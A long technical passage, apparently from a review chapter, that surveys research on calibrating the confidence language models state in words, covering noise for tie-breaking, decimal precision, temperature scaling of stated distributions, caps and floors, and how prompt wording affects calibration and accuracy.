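On SST-2, digit weighting raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would have to reject only 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated confidences, which takes four times as much compute. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23. Digit weighting therefore helps mainly by separating tied answers. It doesn't reduce overconfidence, and it can't be used with models such as Claude that don't expose token probabilities.

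For those models, the obvious approach is to ask for more precise numbers. Beyazit and colleagues tried several such prompts with Claude 3 Sonnet on their pooled data. The recall column gives the smallest usable cell size, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Distinct values | Recall cell size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from 0 to 1 | 15 | 0.444 | 0.77 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 15 | 0.409 | 0.76 |
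| Avoid defaulting to multiples of 0.05 | 34 | 0.344 | 0.79 |
| Two decimal places | 41 | 0.216 | 0.74 |
| Rough value, then a finer one close to it | 45 | 0.194 | 0.80 |
| Twenty values in one reply, one picked at random | 103 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

Asking for a rough value and then a finer one looks the most useful of these methods because it allowed better control of recall without lowering AUROC, but it brought almost no benefit on the separate datasets. More elaborate prompts made the results worse. When Beyazit and colleagues told the Qwen model to score features of the text, choose weights and calculate a probability, arithmetic on these invented weights produced 179 distinct values instead of 28, but AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

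Their own remedy is to add random noise after the model has replied. In the simplest version, the program finds the next higher value the model uses and adds a random amount smaller than the gap. If the model uses 0.90 and 0.95, an answer at 0.90 might become 0.913 or 0.947, but it always stays below an answer at 0.95. On the pooled data, this raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673 and cut the recall cell size from 0.451 to 0.037.

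The noise contains no information about the answers, so adding it just breaks ties at random. This lets a company send exactly 25 answers in 100 to its staff, but it doesn't help identify which of the tied answers most need checking. Two identical messages could also get different treatment, which may be hard to justify in medicine or lending.

A second version trains a small neural network on labelled examples to correct the model's probabilities as well as add noise. Beyazit and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the pooled data, the area was 0.73 for the original numbers, 0.74 for the network with one reply per text and 0.79 with two replies. Averaging the probabilities from 20 replies gave 0.78. The network helped mainly because the same stated probability meant different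 things in different datasets. On the individual datasets, the network did about as well as noise alone.

### Decimals in a distribution

The staged prompt specifies numbers between 0 and 1 but not how many decimals. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models mostly wrote one of 11 values, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, so they reran Claude 3 Sonnet on the IMDB film reviews and asked for two decimals.

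| Measure | One decimal | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| NLL | 0.184 | 0.187 |
| ECE | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Largest calibration gap in any bin | 0.525 | 0.102 |

The calibration figures were measured after temperature scaling, which had already lowered the one-decimal ECE from 0.052. Using two decimals instead of one made the average gap slightly larger and the worst gap much smaller, though the worst gap can come from a bin with very few reviews. The main benefit was a smoother choice of thresholds, since fewer reviews shared the same probability.

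For more than 95% of the reviews, the extra decimal moved the probability by less than 0.2. Wang and colleagues show two reviews whose label it changed, in both cases by lowering the probability that the review was positive from 0.9 to 0.15. One is a positive review that complains at length about the Academy Awards before calling *Boogie Nights* "powerful, raw, and gutsy", so the new label was wrong. The change corrected the label of the other, a negative review that says a film's special effects are "10-20 years before its time" and then compares them to cheap science fiction from the 1970s.

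These two reviews are probably not the only ones whose labels changed, because a rise of 0.4 points in accuracy on 25,000 reviews means about 100 more correct labels. Both reviews mix praise with complaint, and a small change in the prompt seems to have changed how the model read them. Neither 0.9 nor 0.15 reflected how uncertain the label was. Asking twice in slightly different ways could reveal such cases, but a single reply does not, however many decimals it has.

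The number of decimal places matters more when the list of labels is long, because it limits how many labels can have a nonzero probability. With one decimal place and a total of 1, at most ten labels can be above zero, so at least 50 of the 60 voice-assistant intents must get exactly 0. With two decimal places, all 60 can be above zero only if the likeliest gets no more than 0.41. If a model gives one intent 0.99, only one other can get 0.01, and the remaining 58 get 0, which can make the NLL infinite.

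A 0–20 scale would have the same drawback, because its steps of 0.05 would leave at least 40 of the 60 intents at zero. The scale that works best for a single confidence may therefore be too coarse for a full distribution. Wang and colleagues compared decimals only on IMDB, which has just two labels, so rounding distorts the results least there.

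## Rescaling the stated distribution afterwards

Extra decimals make stated probabilities finer, but the probabilities can still be too high or too low overall. Rescaling can correct this afterwards, and a full distribution provides more information for the correction than a single confidence does.

Suppose a model gives two messages 0.8 for sadness, but puts the remaining 0.2 entirely on fear for the first message and splits it evenly among five other emotions for the second. A correction that uses only the 0.8 gives both messages the same corrected value. Temperature scaling uses the whole distribution, so a temperature of 2 lowers sadness to 0.67 for the first message and 0.47 for the second. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows the same effect in Laya, a model that chooses among fixed options. On questions with 11 or more options, Laya's median confidence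 was 0.999 before scaling. Afterwards, the middle 80% of its confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93.

### Softmax applied twice

A conventional classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number τ, the temperature:

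softmax: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

with temperature: pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but it changes token probabilities while the model is writing.

The user normally chooses the τ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples kept apart from the test set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that D. R. Cox published in 1958. It proves that exactly one temperature is best as long as the examples include at least one mistake. If the top label is right every time, which could happen by luck in a very small set, the best temperature is zero, and every answer would become a certainty.

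A stated distribution has no logits, so it is tempting to put the probabilities themselves in the place of z. Wang and colleagues call this "re-softmaxing" and warn against it. Softmax turns (0, 1) into

1 / (1 + e) = 0.269 and e / (1 + e) = 0.731

A stated probability of 1 becomes 0.73 after rescaling when there are two labels. With K labels it becomes e / (K − 1 + e), which is 0.35 for the six emotions and 0.04 for the 60 voice-assistant intents.

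### Taking logarithms first

Wang and colleagues avoid this by reversing the softmax before they apply the temperature. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every label, so ln pₖ equals the logit up to an unknown constant c. That constant cancels:

p̂ₖ = exp((ln pₖ + c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + c)/τ)

= e^(c/τ) · pₖ^(1/τ) / (e^(c/τ) · Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ))

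= pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

The method therefore amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and dividing by the new total. The division also normalizes distributions that didn't sum to 1.

For example, a film review might have stated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. With a temperature of 1.39, the value fitted for Mixtral on IMDB, raising each probability to the power 1/1.39 = 0.719 gives 0.993 and 0.036. Dividing these by their total gives 0.965 and 0.035.

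### What happens to a stated zero

Wang and colleagues' published code adds one billionth to every probability before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. The temperature fitted for Claude 2 on the emotion dataset was 1.26. Applied to the self-pitying message, it lowers sadness from 0.8 to 0.69 and raises each of the four emotions at 0.05 to 0.077. Surprise rises from 0 to about 6 in 100 million, which is still effectively zero.

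When the true label was given a probability of zero, the penalty depends on the temperature. A probability of one billionth has an NLL of 20.7. A temperature of 1.67 lowers this to about 12.4, and a temperature of 0.83 raises it to about 25.

A larger constant would reduce the penalty for such mistakes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), which works with token probabilities and repeated samples, adds a constant such as 0.01 to each outcome before dividing by the total. Surprise would then get a probability of 0.01 / 1.06 = 0.009 and a penalty of 4.7. The constant has to be smaller for longer lists of labels, because adding 0.01 to each of 60 intents would cut a stated 0.99 to 0.63.

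In *LAVA* (2025), GPT-5 names up to five likely causes of a death, with high, medium or low confidence. The correction gives each rank a weight fitted on labelled cases, then divides the remaining probability among the unlisted causes according to how common they are. Allowing more decimal places also reduces the number of zero probabilities, and Wang and Li allowed up to four.

### Gains over the uncorrected numbers

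The table shows results for the staged prompt before and after correction with logarithms, at a sampling temperature of 0.

| Dataset and measure | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ECE | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| IMDB, NLL | 0.260 → 0.244 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.334 → 0.276 |
| IMDB, fitted temperature | 1.12 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Emotion, ECE | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
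| Emotion, NLL | 1.505 → 1.450 | 2.106 → 2.301 | 2.637 → 1.979 |
| Emotion, fitted temperature | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Amazon Massive, ECE | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |
| Amazon Massive, NLL | 3.205 → 2.301 | 2.762 → 1.806 | 3.374 → 2.458 |
| Amazon Massive, fitted temperature | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

ECE fell in all nine cases, and did so again when Wang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1. Dividing Mixtral's stated probabilities by their total, without fitting a temperature, would have shown how much of its improvement came from correcting the totals.

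The NLL rose in one case, Claude 3 Sonnet on Emotion. Its temperature of 0.83 sharpened the distributions, which increased the penalty for giving the true label zero probability. Wang and colleagues chose temperatures by minimizing either NLL or ECE, and the increase suggests that they used ECE here. On Amazon Massive, the temperatures were well above 1, which reduced the penalty. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the penalty fell by 40% and the NLL by 35%, so most of its NLL probably came from requests whose true intent it had given zero probability.

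Even after correction, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral had a higher NLL on Emotion than the 1.792 of equal probabilities.

### The comparison with direct scaling

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also report results for the shortcut they warn against, which puts the stated probabilities directly into the temperature formula. They compared the two methods on the texts for which all three models gave usable replies. Each cell gives the result with logarithms, then the result with direct scaling.

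| Dataset and measure | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ECE | 0.031, 0.016 | 0.010, 0.008 | 0.018, 0.024 |
| Emotion, ECE | 0.032, 0.034 | 0.041, 0.048 | 0.050, 0.088 |
| Amazon Massive, ECE | 0.071, 0.050 | 0.073, 0.022 | 0.100, 0.065 |
| Average ECE | 0.045, 0.033 | 0.041, 0.026 | 0.056, 0.059 |
| IMDB, NLL | 0.244, 0.224 | 0.184, 0.175 | 0.276, 0.213 |
| Emotion, NLL | 1.450, 1.330 | 2.240, 1.319 | 1.980, 1.354 |
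| Amazon Massive, NLL | 2.285, 1.539 | 1.830, 1.185 | 2.460, 1.738 |
| Average NLL | 1.326, 1.031 | 1.418, 0.893 | 1.572, 1.102 |

Direct scaling had the lower NLL in all nine cases. Its average ECE was lower for both Claude models and slightly higher for Mixtral, but its ECE on Emotion was higher for all three models. Direct scaling also brought every model's NLL on Emotion below 1.792.

Wang and colleagues reply that the shortcut is "not a correct calibration procedure". In their view, it makes the distribution too flat and then needs a very low temperature to sharpen it again. The fitted temperatures were between 0.16 and 0.37, whereas correcting an overconfident model should require one above 1.

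This argument treats the two temperatures as if they measured the same thing. The formulas for the ratio between two labels show that they don't:

logarithms first: p̂ᵢ / p̂ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/τ)

direct: p̂ᵢ / p̂ⱼ = exp((pᵢ − pⱼ)/τ)

The first temperature acts on the ratios between probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. The second, direct temperature acts on the differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so it has to be small for any label to end up much more probable than the rest. A direct temperature of 0.2 therefore doesn't imply that the original numbers were underconfident. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the direct temperature should be below e / (K − 1 + e) for K labels, or 0.04 for 60 labels, but their fitted values on Amazon Massive were 0.16 and 0.17.

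For a conventional classifier, Mattei and Loureiro prove that scaling the logarithms of its probabilities gives exactly the same result as scaling its logits. But a language model writes "0.8" as text, not as the output of a softmax over six emotions, so there are no underlying logits that make one method correct. Both methods are formulas with one adjustable parameter, and the fair way to compare them is by how well their results predict the labels of new texts.

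A better objection to direct scaling is that no temperature makes it leave well-calibrated probabilities unchanged. In *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026) discuss the requirement that a method be able to do this, known as including the identity map. The logarithm method meets it at a temperature of 1. The table shows the result of applying the temperatures fitted for Claude 2 on IMDB to four stated probabilities.

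| Stated probability | Logarithms first, τ = 1.12 | Direct, τ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.963 |
| 0.90 | 0.877 | 0.935 |
| 0.70 | 0.681 | 0.791 |

Direct scaling lowers the extreme values and raises the middle ones, so it would harm a well-calibrated model. This objection doesn't invalidate the measured results, because the three models tested were not well calibrated.

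### Caps and floors

The first row of the table suggests why direct scaling did well. However confident the model is, the corrected probability can't go above a cap or below a floor:

1 / (K − 1 + e^(1/τ)) ≤ p̂ₖ ≤ e^(1/τ) / (K − 1 + e^(1/τ))

For Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon Massive, where τ was 0.16, the limits are 0.0017 and 0.90. If the model states zero for the true label, the NLL for that message is then at most 6.4, compared with about 13 under the logarithm method. On Emotion, it is 4.6 instead of about 24. If Claude 3 Sonnet stated zero for the true emotion in one message out of 20, that difference would account for its whole improvement in NLL.

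In *Probability Bounding*, Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2025) studied caps and floors as a standalone correction. They fit both limits on labelled data. They prove that, with two labels, suitable limits reduce calibration error if the model's high probabilities are consistently too high and its low ones too low. They tested the method on conventional image and text classifiers. On newsgroup posts, limits alone cut ECE from 0.290 to 0.120, temperature scaling alone cut it to 0.062, and the two together cut it to 0.058. Limits alone did not improve an image classifier that was slightly underconfident.

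In those tests, temperature scaling helped more than limits did. Stated distributions may be different because they contain so many exact zeros, which a temperature barely changes. Capping can't fully explain direct scaling's results, since that method also changes the middle of the range. One way to test the effect of capping would be to add a floor of about 0.01 to the logarithm method on Emotion and see whether its NLL matches direct scaling's. Some researchers already set limits by hand; *Pinocchio* (2026), for example, keeps one of its corrected confidences between 0.01 and 0.99.

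### What a fitted temperature can't do

Every fitted correction needs labelled data. Wang and colleagues used about 5,000 film reviews and about 2,000 texts from each of the other datasets, but far fewer may be enough. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples improved calibration substantially, though it corrected token probabilities on mathematics questions.

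Borrowing a parameter from someone else is risky. Forecasting systems often sharpen a model's probabilities because models tend to hedge towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that a common way of doing this is a form of Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of a probability by one fitted number and can add another:

p̂ = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With b = 0 and a = 1/τ, this is temperature scaling for two labels. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a = √3 from earlier work, and the average Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

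Temperature scaling also keeps the labels within a reply in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change and two labels tied at 0.4 remain tied. Across replies, the order of the top probabilities can change, as it did for the two messages that both had 0.8 for sadness. This could separate some tied answers, but no one appears to have tested whether it ranks the more doubtful ones lower.

When the model gives only a single confidence per answer, a strictly increasing correction can't change how the answers rank. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any such correction leaves AUROC unchanged. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, applied the logarithm method to single confidences on medical exam questions by treating each as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect".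 The fitted temperature of 47.9 squeezed confidences of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62 but kept the answers in the same order.

A temperature also can't move a single confidence from above one half to below it. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of school science questions. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which can shift every confidence downwards, reduced it to 0.030. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA (0.302 against 0.008). Temperature scaling is less limited on a full distribution, because flattening can lower the top probability as far as 1/K.

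More flexible corrections can adjust each label separately, which would help if a model regularly overused "joy", for example. They can also change which label ranks first, and they need more data. *CalArena* (2026) warns that matrix scaling, which lets every label's score affect every other's, has K(K + 1) parameters and easily overfits. That is 42 parameters for the six emotions but 3,660 for the 60 intents, which is more than the number of labelled requests Wang and colleagues had for fitting.

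## Differences between models, tasks and wordings

The best temperature for correcting the staged prompt's probabilities ranged from 0.64 for Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews to 1.75 for Mixtral on emotions, so a correction fitted to one model and dataset can make the probabilities worse on another. Similarly, a prompt wording that gets sensible probabilities from one model may lead another to give 95% for everything.

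### The same prompt on different tasks

Models lower their confidence on hard tasks much less than they should. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions from four datasets and had them state their confidence in each answer. The average ECE was 0.15 on science questions (SciQ), 0.37 on trivia (TriviaQA), 0.55 on questions typed into Google (Natural Questions) and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works.

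Accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, and ECE was 46 points higher. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell by only a few points from the easiest dataset to the hardest. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern across ten datasets, where average accuracy ranged from about 50% to 90% while confidence stayed high.

A confidence threshold chosen on one task is therefore unsafe to use on another. A company that finds labels with confidence above 0.9 reliable for simple requests, such as turning down the volume, can't assume the same for remarks about feelings.

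### Simple and complex prompts

Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on 11 models. Some prompts asked for a "confidence score" and others for a "probability". Some explained what the number should take into account, such as the difficulty of the task and gaps in the model's knowledge. Others included solved examples or asked for four ranked guesses. The "combo" prompt combined the word "probability", the explanation, five examples and a request for a "best guess".

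The results depended on model size. The small models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the large ones ranged from Qwen 1.5 32B to GPT-4o. The table shows how each change affected the reliability of the stated confidences.

| Change to the prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| "Probability" instead of "confidence score" | Largest improvement | Modest improvement |
| Solved examples | Worse | Larger improvement |
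| Four ranked guesses | Worse | Larger improvement |
| Several changes combined | Worse | Largest improvement |

With the combined prompt, the large models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 7% on average. GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly with this prompt than with a basic one. Like the staged prompt, the combined prompt asks for only the guess and the probability, with "no other words or explanation". Large models can evidently be fairly well calibrated under that restriction, at least on short questions, though Yang and colleagues did not test the combined prompt without the restriction.

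The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, failed in a different way, often copying a confidence from the examples instead of estimating one for its own answer. Even without that problem, its confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Yang and colleagues left the model out of the comparison.

### What small models can handle

The staged prompt contains three requests and two output constraints, so it is closer to the complex prompts than to the simple ones. It is probably most similar to the prompt for four ranked guesses, which also requires several numbers and made the small models worse. A small model may therefore do better if the user asks only for a label and the probability that the label is right.

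This is only a guess, since Yang and colleagues did not test a staged prompt, and Wang and colleagues did not test theirs on models this small. The combined prompt may also have failed because of its examples rather than its length. In one example, the question is which country is Europe's largest silk producer, and the answer is "Environment of Italy", with a probability of 0.89. A small model may learn from this to give nonsensical answers high confidence, while a large model may learn only the format.

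Size is also not the only thing that matters. The ECE of Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, halved on multiple-choice questions when Wang, Ma and Liu asked for a full distribution. But the model reasoned in writing before giving its numbers, which the staged prompt doesn't allow.

A simple prompt doesn't guarantee useful numbers either. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B a set of 1,000 trivia questions and asked for only an answer and a percentage. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than guessing. Cacioli had earlier found near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of replies from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

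If Gemma 3 4B followed this pattern when writing a distribution over the six emotions, it might give 0.95 to one and 0.01 to each of the others, whatever the message. The distribution would sum to 1 and have the right format but would contain almost no information about how doubtful the label was.

The model's token probabilities and activations were more informative than its stated confidence. The entropy of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and a linear probe on its activations reached 0.837. Cacioli tried to train the model to state confidence that reflected this information, using its success rate over ten attempts at each question as the target.

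The first version used only questions for which the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, so the model had no examples of low confidence, and its AUROC fell to 0.509. A follow-up version that included the other questions raised AUROC to 0.774, but the model almost always wrote 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

### Lower error without better judgment

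A prompt can reduce calibration error by making answers more accurate, even if the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes. A 2023 comparison of five prompts by Xiong and colleagues shows this clearly. No prompt was consistently the best. The table gives accuracy and ECE for GPT-3.5 with four of the prompts. The fifth, which asks about the answer in a fresh chat, was the steadiest on GPT-4.

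| Task | Plain request | Reasoning first | Confidence in each step | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 28.0%, 0.66 | 80.3%, 0.10 | 76.2%, 0.22 | 22.8%, 0.20 |
| Working out dates | 47.0%, 0.48 | 73.2%, 0.23 | 63.6%, 0.26 | 33.3%, 0.26 |
| Common sense | 65.8%, 0.26 | 67.9%, 0.22 | 68.7%, 0.17 | 61.3%, 0.14 |
| Law | 45.5%, 0.44 | 51.7%, 0.37 | 49.6%, 0.27 | 42.2%, 0.17 |
| Business ethics | 67.0%, 0.23 | 61.0%, 0.30 | 61.6%, 0.27 | 67.0%, 0.12 |

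On mathematics, both reasoning and the top-k prompt greatly reduced the error, but for opposite reasons. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE:

plain request: 0.28 + 0.66 = 0.94

reasoning first: 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90

top-k: 0.23 + 0.20 = 0.43

Reasoning raised accuracy to about the level of the model's confidence, which barely changed. The top-k prompt halved confidence, while accuracy fell slightly. Both prompts lowered the ECE, but that alone does not show that the model became better at judging its own answers.

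GPT-4 provides an extreme case. When it reasoned first, it got 93.6% of the same mathematics problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore

|0.936 − 1.00| = 0.064

which looks excellent. But its AUROC was only 0.5, because the confidence never varied. With the plain request, GPT-4 had a much worse ECE (0.31) but an AUROC of 0.81. The prompt with the lower calibration error had removed a useful warning signal.

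The same effect complicates comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, and partly because they were less overconfident. A newer model may likewise have a low ECE on an easy classification task only because it rarely makes mistakes there. Comparisons of prompts or models should therefore report accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE.

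### Rewording the request

By 2023, two well-known papers disagreed about stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found it fairly well calibrated, while Xiong and colleagues found it badly overconfident. The wording of their prompts explains at least part of the disagreement. When Yang and colleagues ran both papers' basic prompts on the same models and questions, the Tian prompt gave better calibrated numbers, especially with large models. The Tian prompt asks for a "best guess" and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 1, while the Xiong prompt asks for an answer and "your confidence in this answer", from 0 to 100.

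Xia and colleagues measured how much stated confidence varies when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They first reworded the instruction to answer the question and kept only replies with the same meaning. They then reworded the request for confidence instead. Its seven versions used three numeric scales, swapped "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases such as "Almost certain". For each question they computed the standard deviation of the confidences, and defined

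robustness = 1 − average standard deviation

Rewording the instruction to answer gave a robustness of 0.986, and rewording the request for confidence gave 0.913. These correspond to typical variations of 0.014 and 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the 0.087 variation comes from converting phrases to numbers, since "Almost certain" counts as 0.95 and no phrase counts as 1. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, particularly when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

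These averages hide some drastic changes. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave answers with the same meaning under all ten versions of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 1 in five cases and 0 in the other five. The versions differed only in details of wording, such as "Answer the question" versus "Provide an answer for the question".

High robustness can be a bad sign, because a model that writes 95% for everything is perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore tested whether confidence changed when the answer did. Stated confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. This gap was 0.18 to 0.28 when they instead asked the models whether an answer was true and used the token probability of "True" as the confidence.

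A larger difference is not always an improvement, since this measure does not depend on which answer is right. Llama 70B gave two different answers when asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It assigned a confidence of 1 to "convex", which is wrong, and 0 to "concave", which is right.

Text unrelated to the task can also affect the numbers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added praise, criticism or nonsense to the start of prompts for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between the models' stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen answer.

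| Text added to the prompt | Average confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism, such as "That responses were totally wrong" | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise, such as "You are a genius" | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense, such as a talk with a toaster | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise raised confidence most, but criticism and nonsense raised it too, so some of the effect may come from adding any irrelevant text. The increases were small. The weaker correlation matters more, because the written numbers were less closely related to the token probabilities. Telling the models to match their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

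Assigning the model a personality had little effect on calibration in an older test. Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was either "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT". Its ECE was 0.274 with the confident personality and 0.281 with the cautious one.

Confidence scores in solved examples had a clearer influence. Zhang and colleagues gave models two examples with different pairs of scores. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores clustered together, and a very high score in either example pushed the models' scores towards 8 to 10. Pairs of close but different scores, such as 5 and 6, worked best. The staged prompt avoids this problem because it has no examples. A user who adds a sample dict to show the format should check whether the model copies its numbers.

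### Reordering the labels

A classification prompt also has to list the labels in some order. Wang and colleagues tried five orders of emotions with Claude 3 Sonnet, and its accuracy across them was 0.542, plus or minus 0.004. On 2,000 messages, a difference of 0.004 is only eight correct labels.

Individual labels may have changed even though accuracy was stable. If a new order corrected 100 labels and made 100 correct ones wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but 200 customers would be treated differently. Counting the labels that change between orders would show whether this happened. Asking for two decimals had a similar mixed effect on film reviews.

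The result may also not hold for longer lists of labels. The test used only six emotions, whereas a model choosing from 60 intents has to find the right one among many similar names. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test on their 60-label dataset or with the other two models.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking a model for probabilities could make its labels more or less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks, including judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering general-knowledge questions. They ran 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with and without a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and kept everything else the same.

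The tasks had different numbers of options, so they adjusted accuracy for guessing:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, regardless of the number of options. An accuracy of 70% on a task with two options becomes (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

Asking for a confidence made no significant difference. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, averaged 0.405 without the request and either 0.405 or 0.413 with it, depending on the prompt. Models further trained to follow instructions averaged 0.370 without it and 0.367 with it.

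The test could have missed a small effect. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.017 for these differences, so a change of 0.03 in either direction would be hard to detect. On a task with two options, a change of that size equals 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The averages could also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

With one of the two prompts, the request lowered the base models' average token probability for the chosen answer from 0.617 to 0.569. The instruction-tuned models showed no significant change. In a separate test, the confidences in the examples affected both accuracy and the models' own confidences, so a badly chosen example could do more harm than the request.

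The table compares types of task, using results from Wang, Ma and Liu on multiple-choice exams and from Li and colleagues on contest mathematics. The first two rows give normalized accuracy and the others give ordinary accuracy.

| Task | Models | Answer only | With one confidence | With a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Base | 0.405 | 0.405 or 0.413 | Not tested |
| Classification | Instruction-tuned | 0.370 | 0.367 | Not tested |
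| Multiple-choice exams | GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Contest mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.5% | 51.5% | 49.1% |

Accuracy clearly falls only in mathematics, and some of that drop may come from replies that hit the length limit. Choosing from a short list requires little written work, so an extra request has less to disrupt. For a task like sorting customer messages, asking for one confidence is unlikely to change average accuracy much. There is less evidence that this holds for a full distribution, because Zhang and colleagues did not ask for one in their classification tests.

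Asking for several guesses may reduce accuracy more than asking for a single confidence does. With GPT-3.5, the top-k prompt was less accurate than the plain request on four of the five tasks that Xiong and colleagues tested, by 3 to 14 percentage points. Both prompts asked for confidence, so the extra guesses most likely caused the drop.

One experiment suggests that confidence ratings can improve accuracy when a program combines several replies. Zhang and colleagues took 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano. When the model was not asked for its confidence, a majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When the model rated each answer from 0 to 10 and the program weighted the votes by those ratings, accuracy rose to 78.3%. The weighting may account for the whole gain, or asking for ratings may have changed the answers. An unweighted vote over the replies that included ratings would distinguish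 these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

Stated confidence may not be the best input for such a program when token probabilities are available. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) studied questions whose options join two answers, such as "a marker AND chalk" for writing on a whiteboard. Their program scores each answer separately and then applies the logic that joins them. They got the strongest evidence by having the model choose between a statement and its opposite and reading the token probabilities of the two choices. Three alternatives, including stated confidence, did less well.
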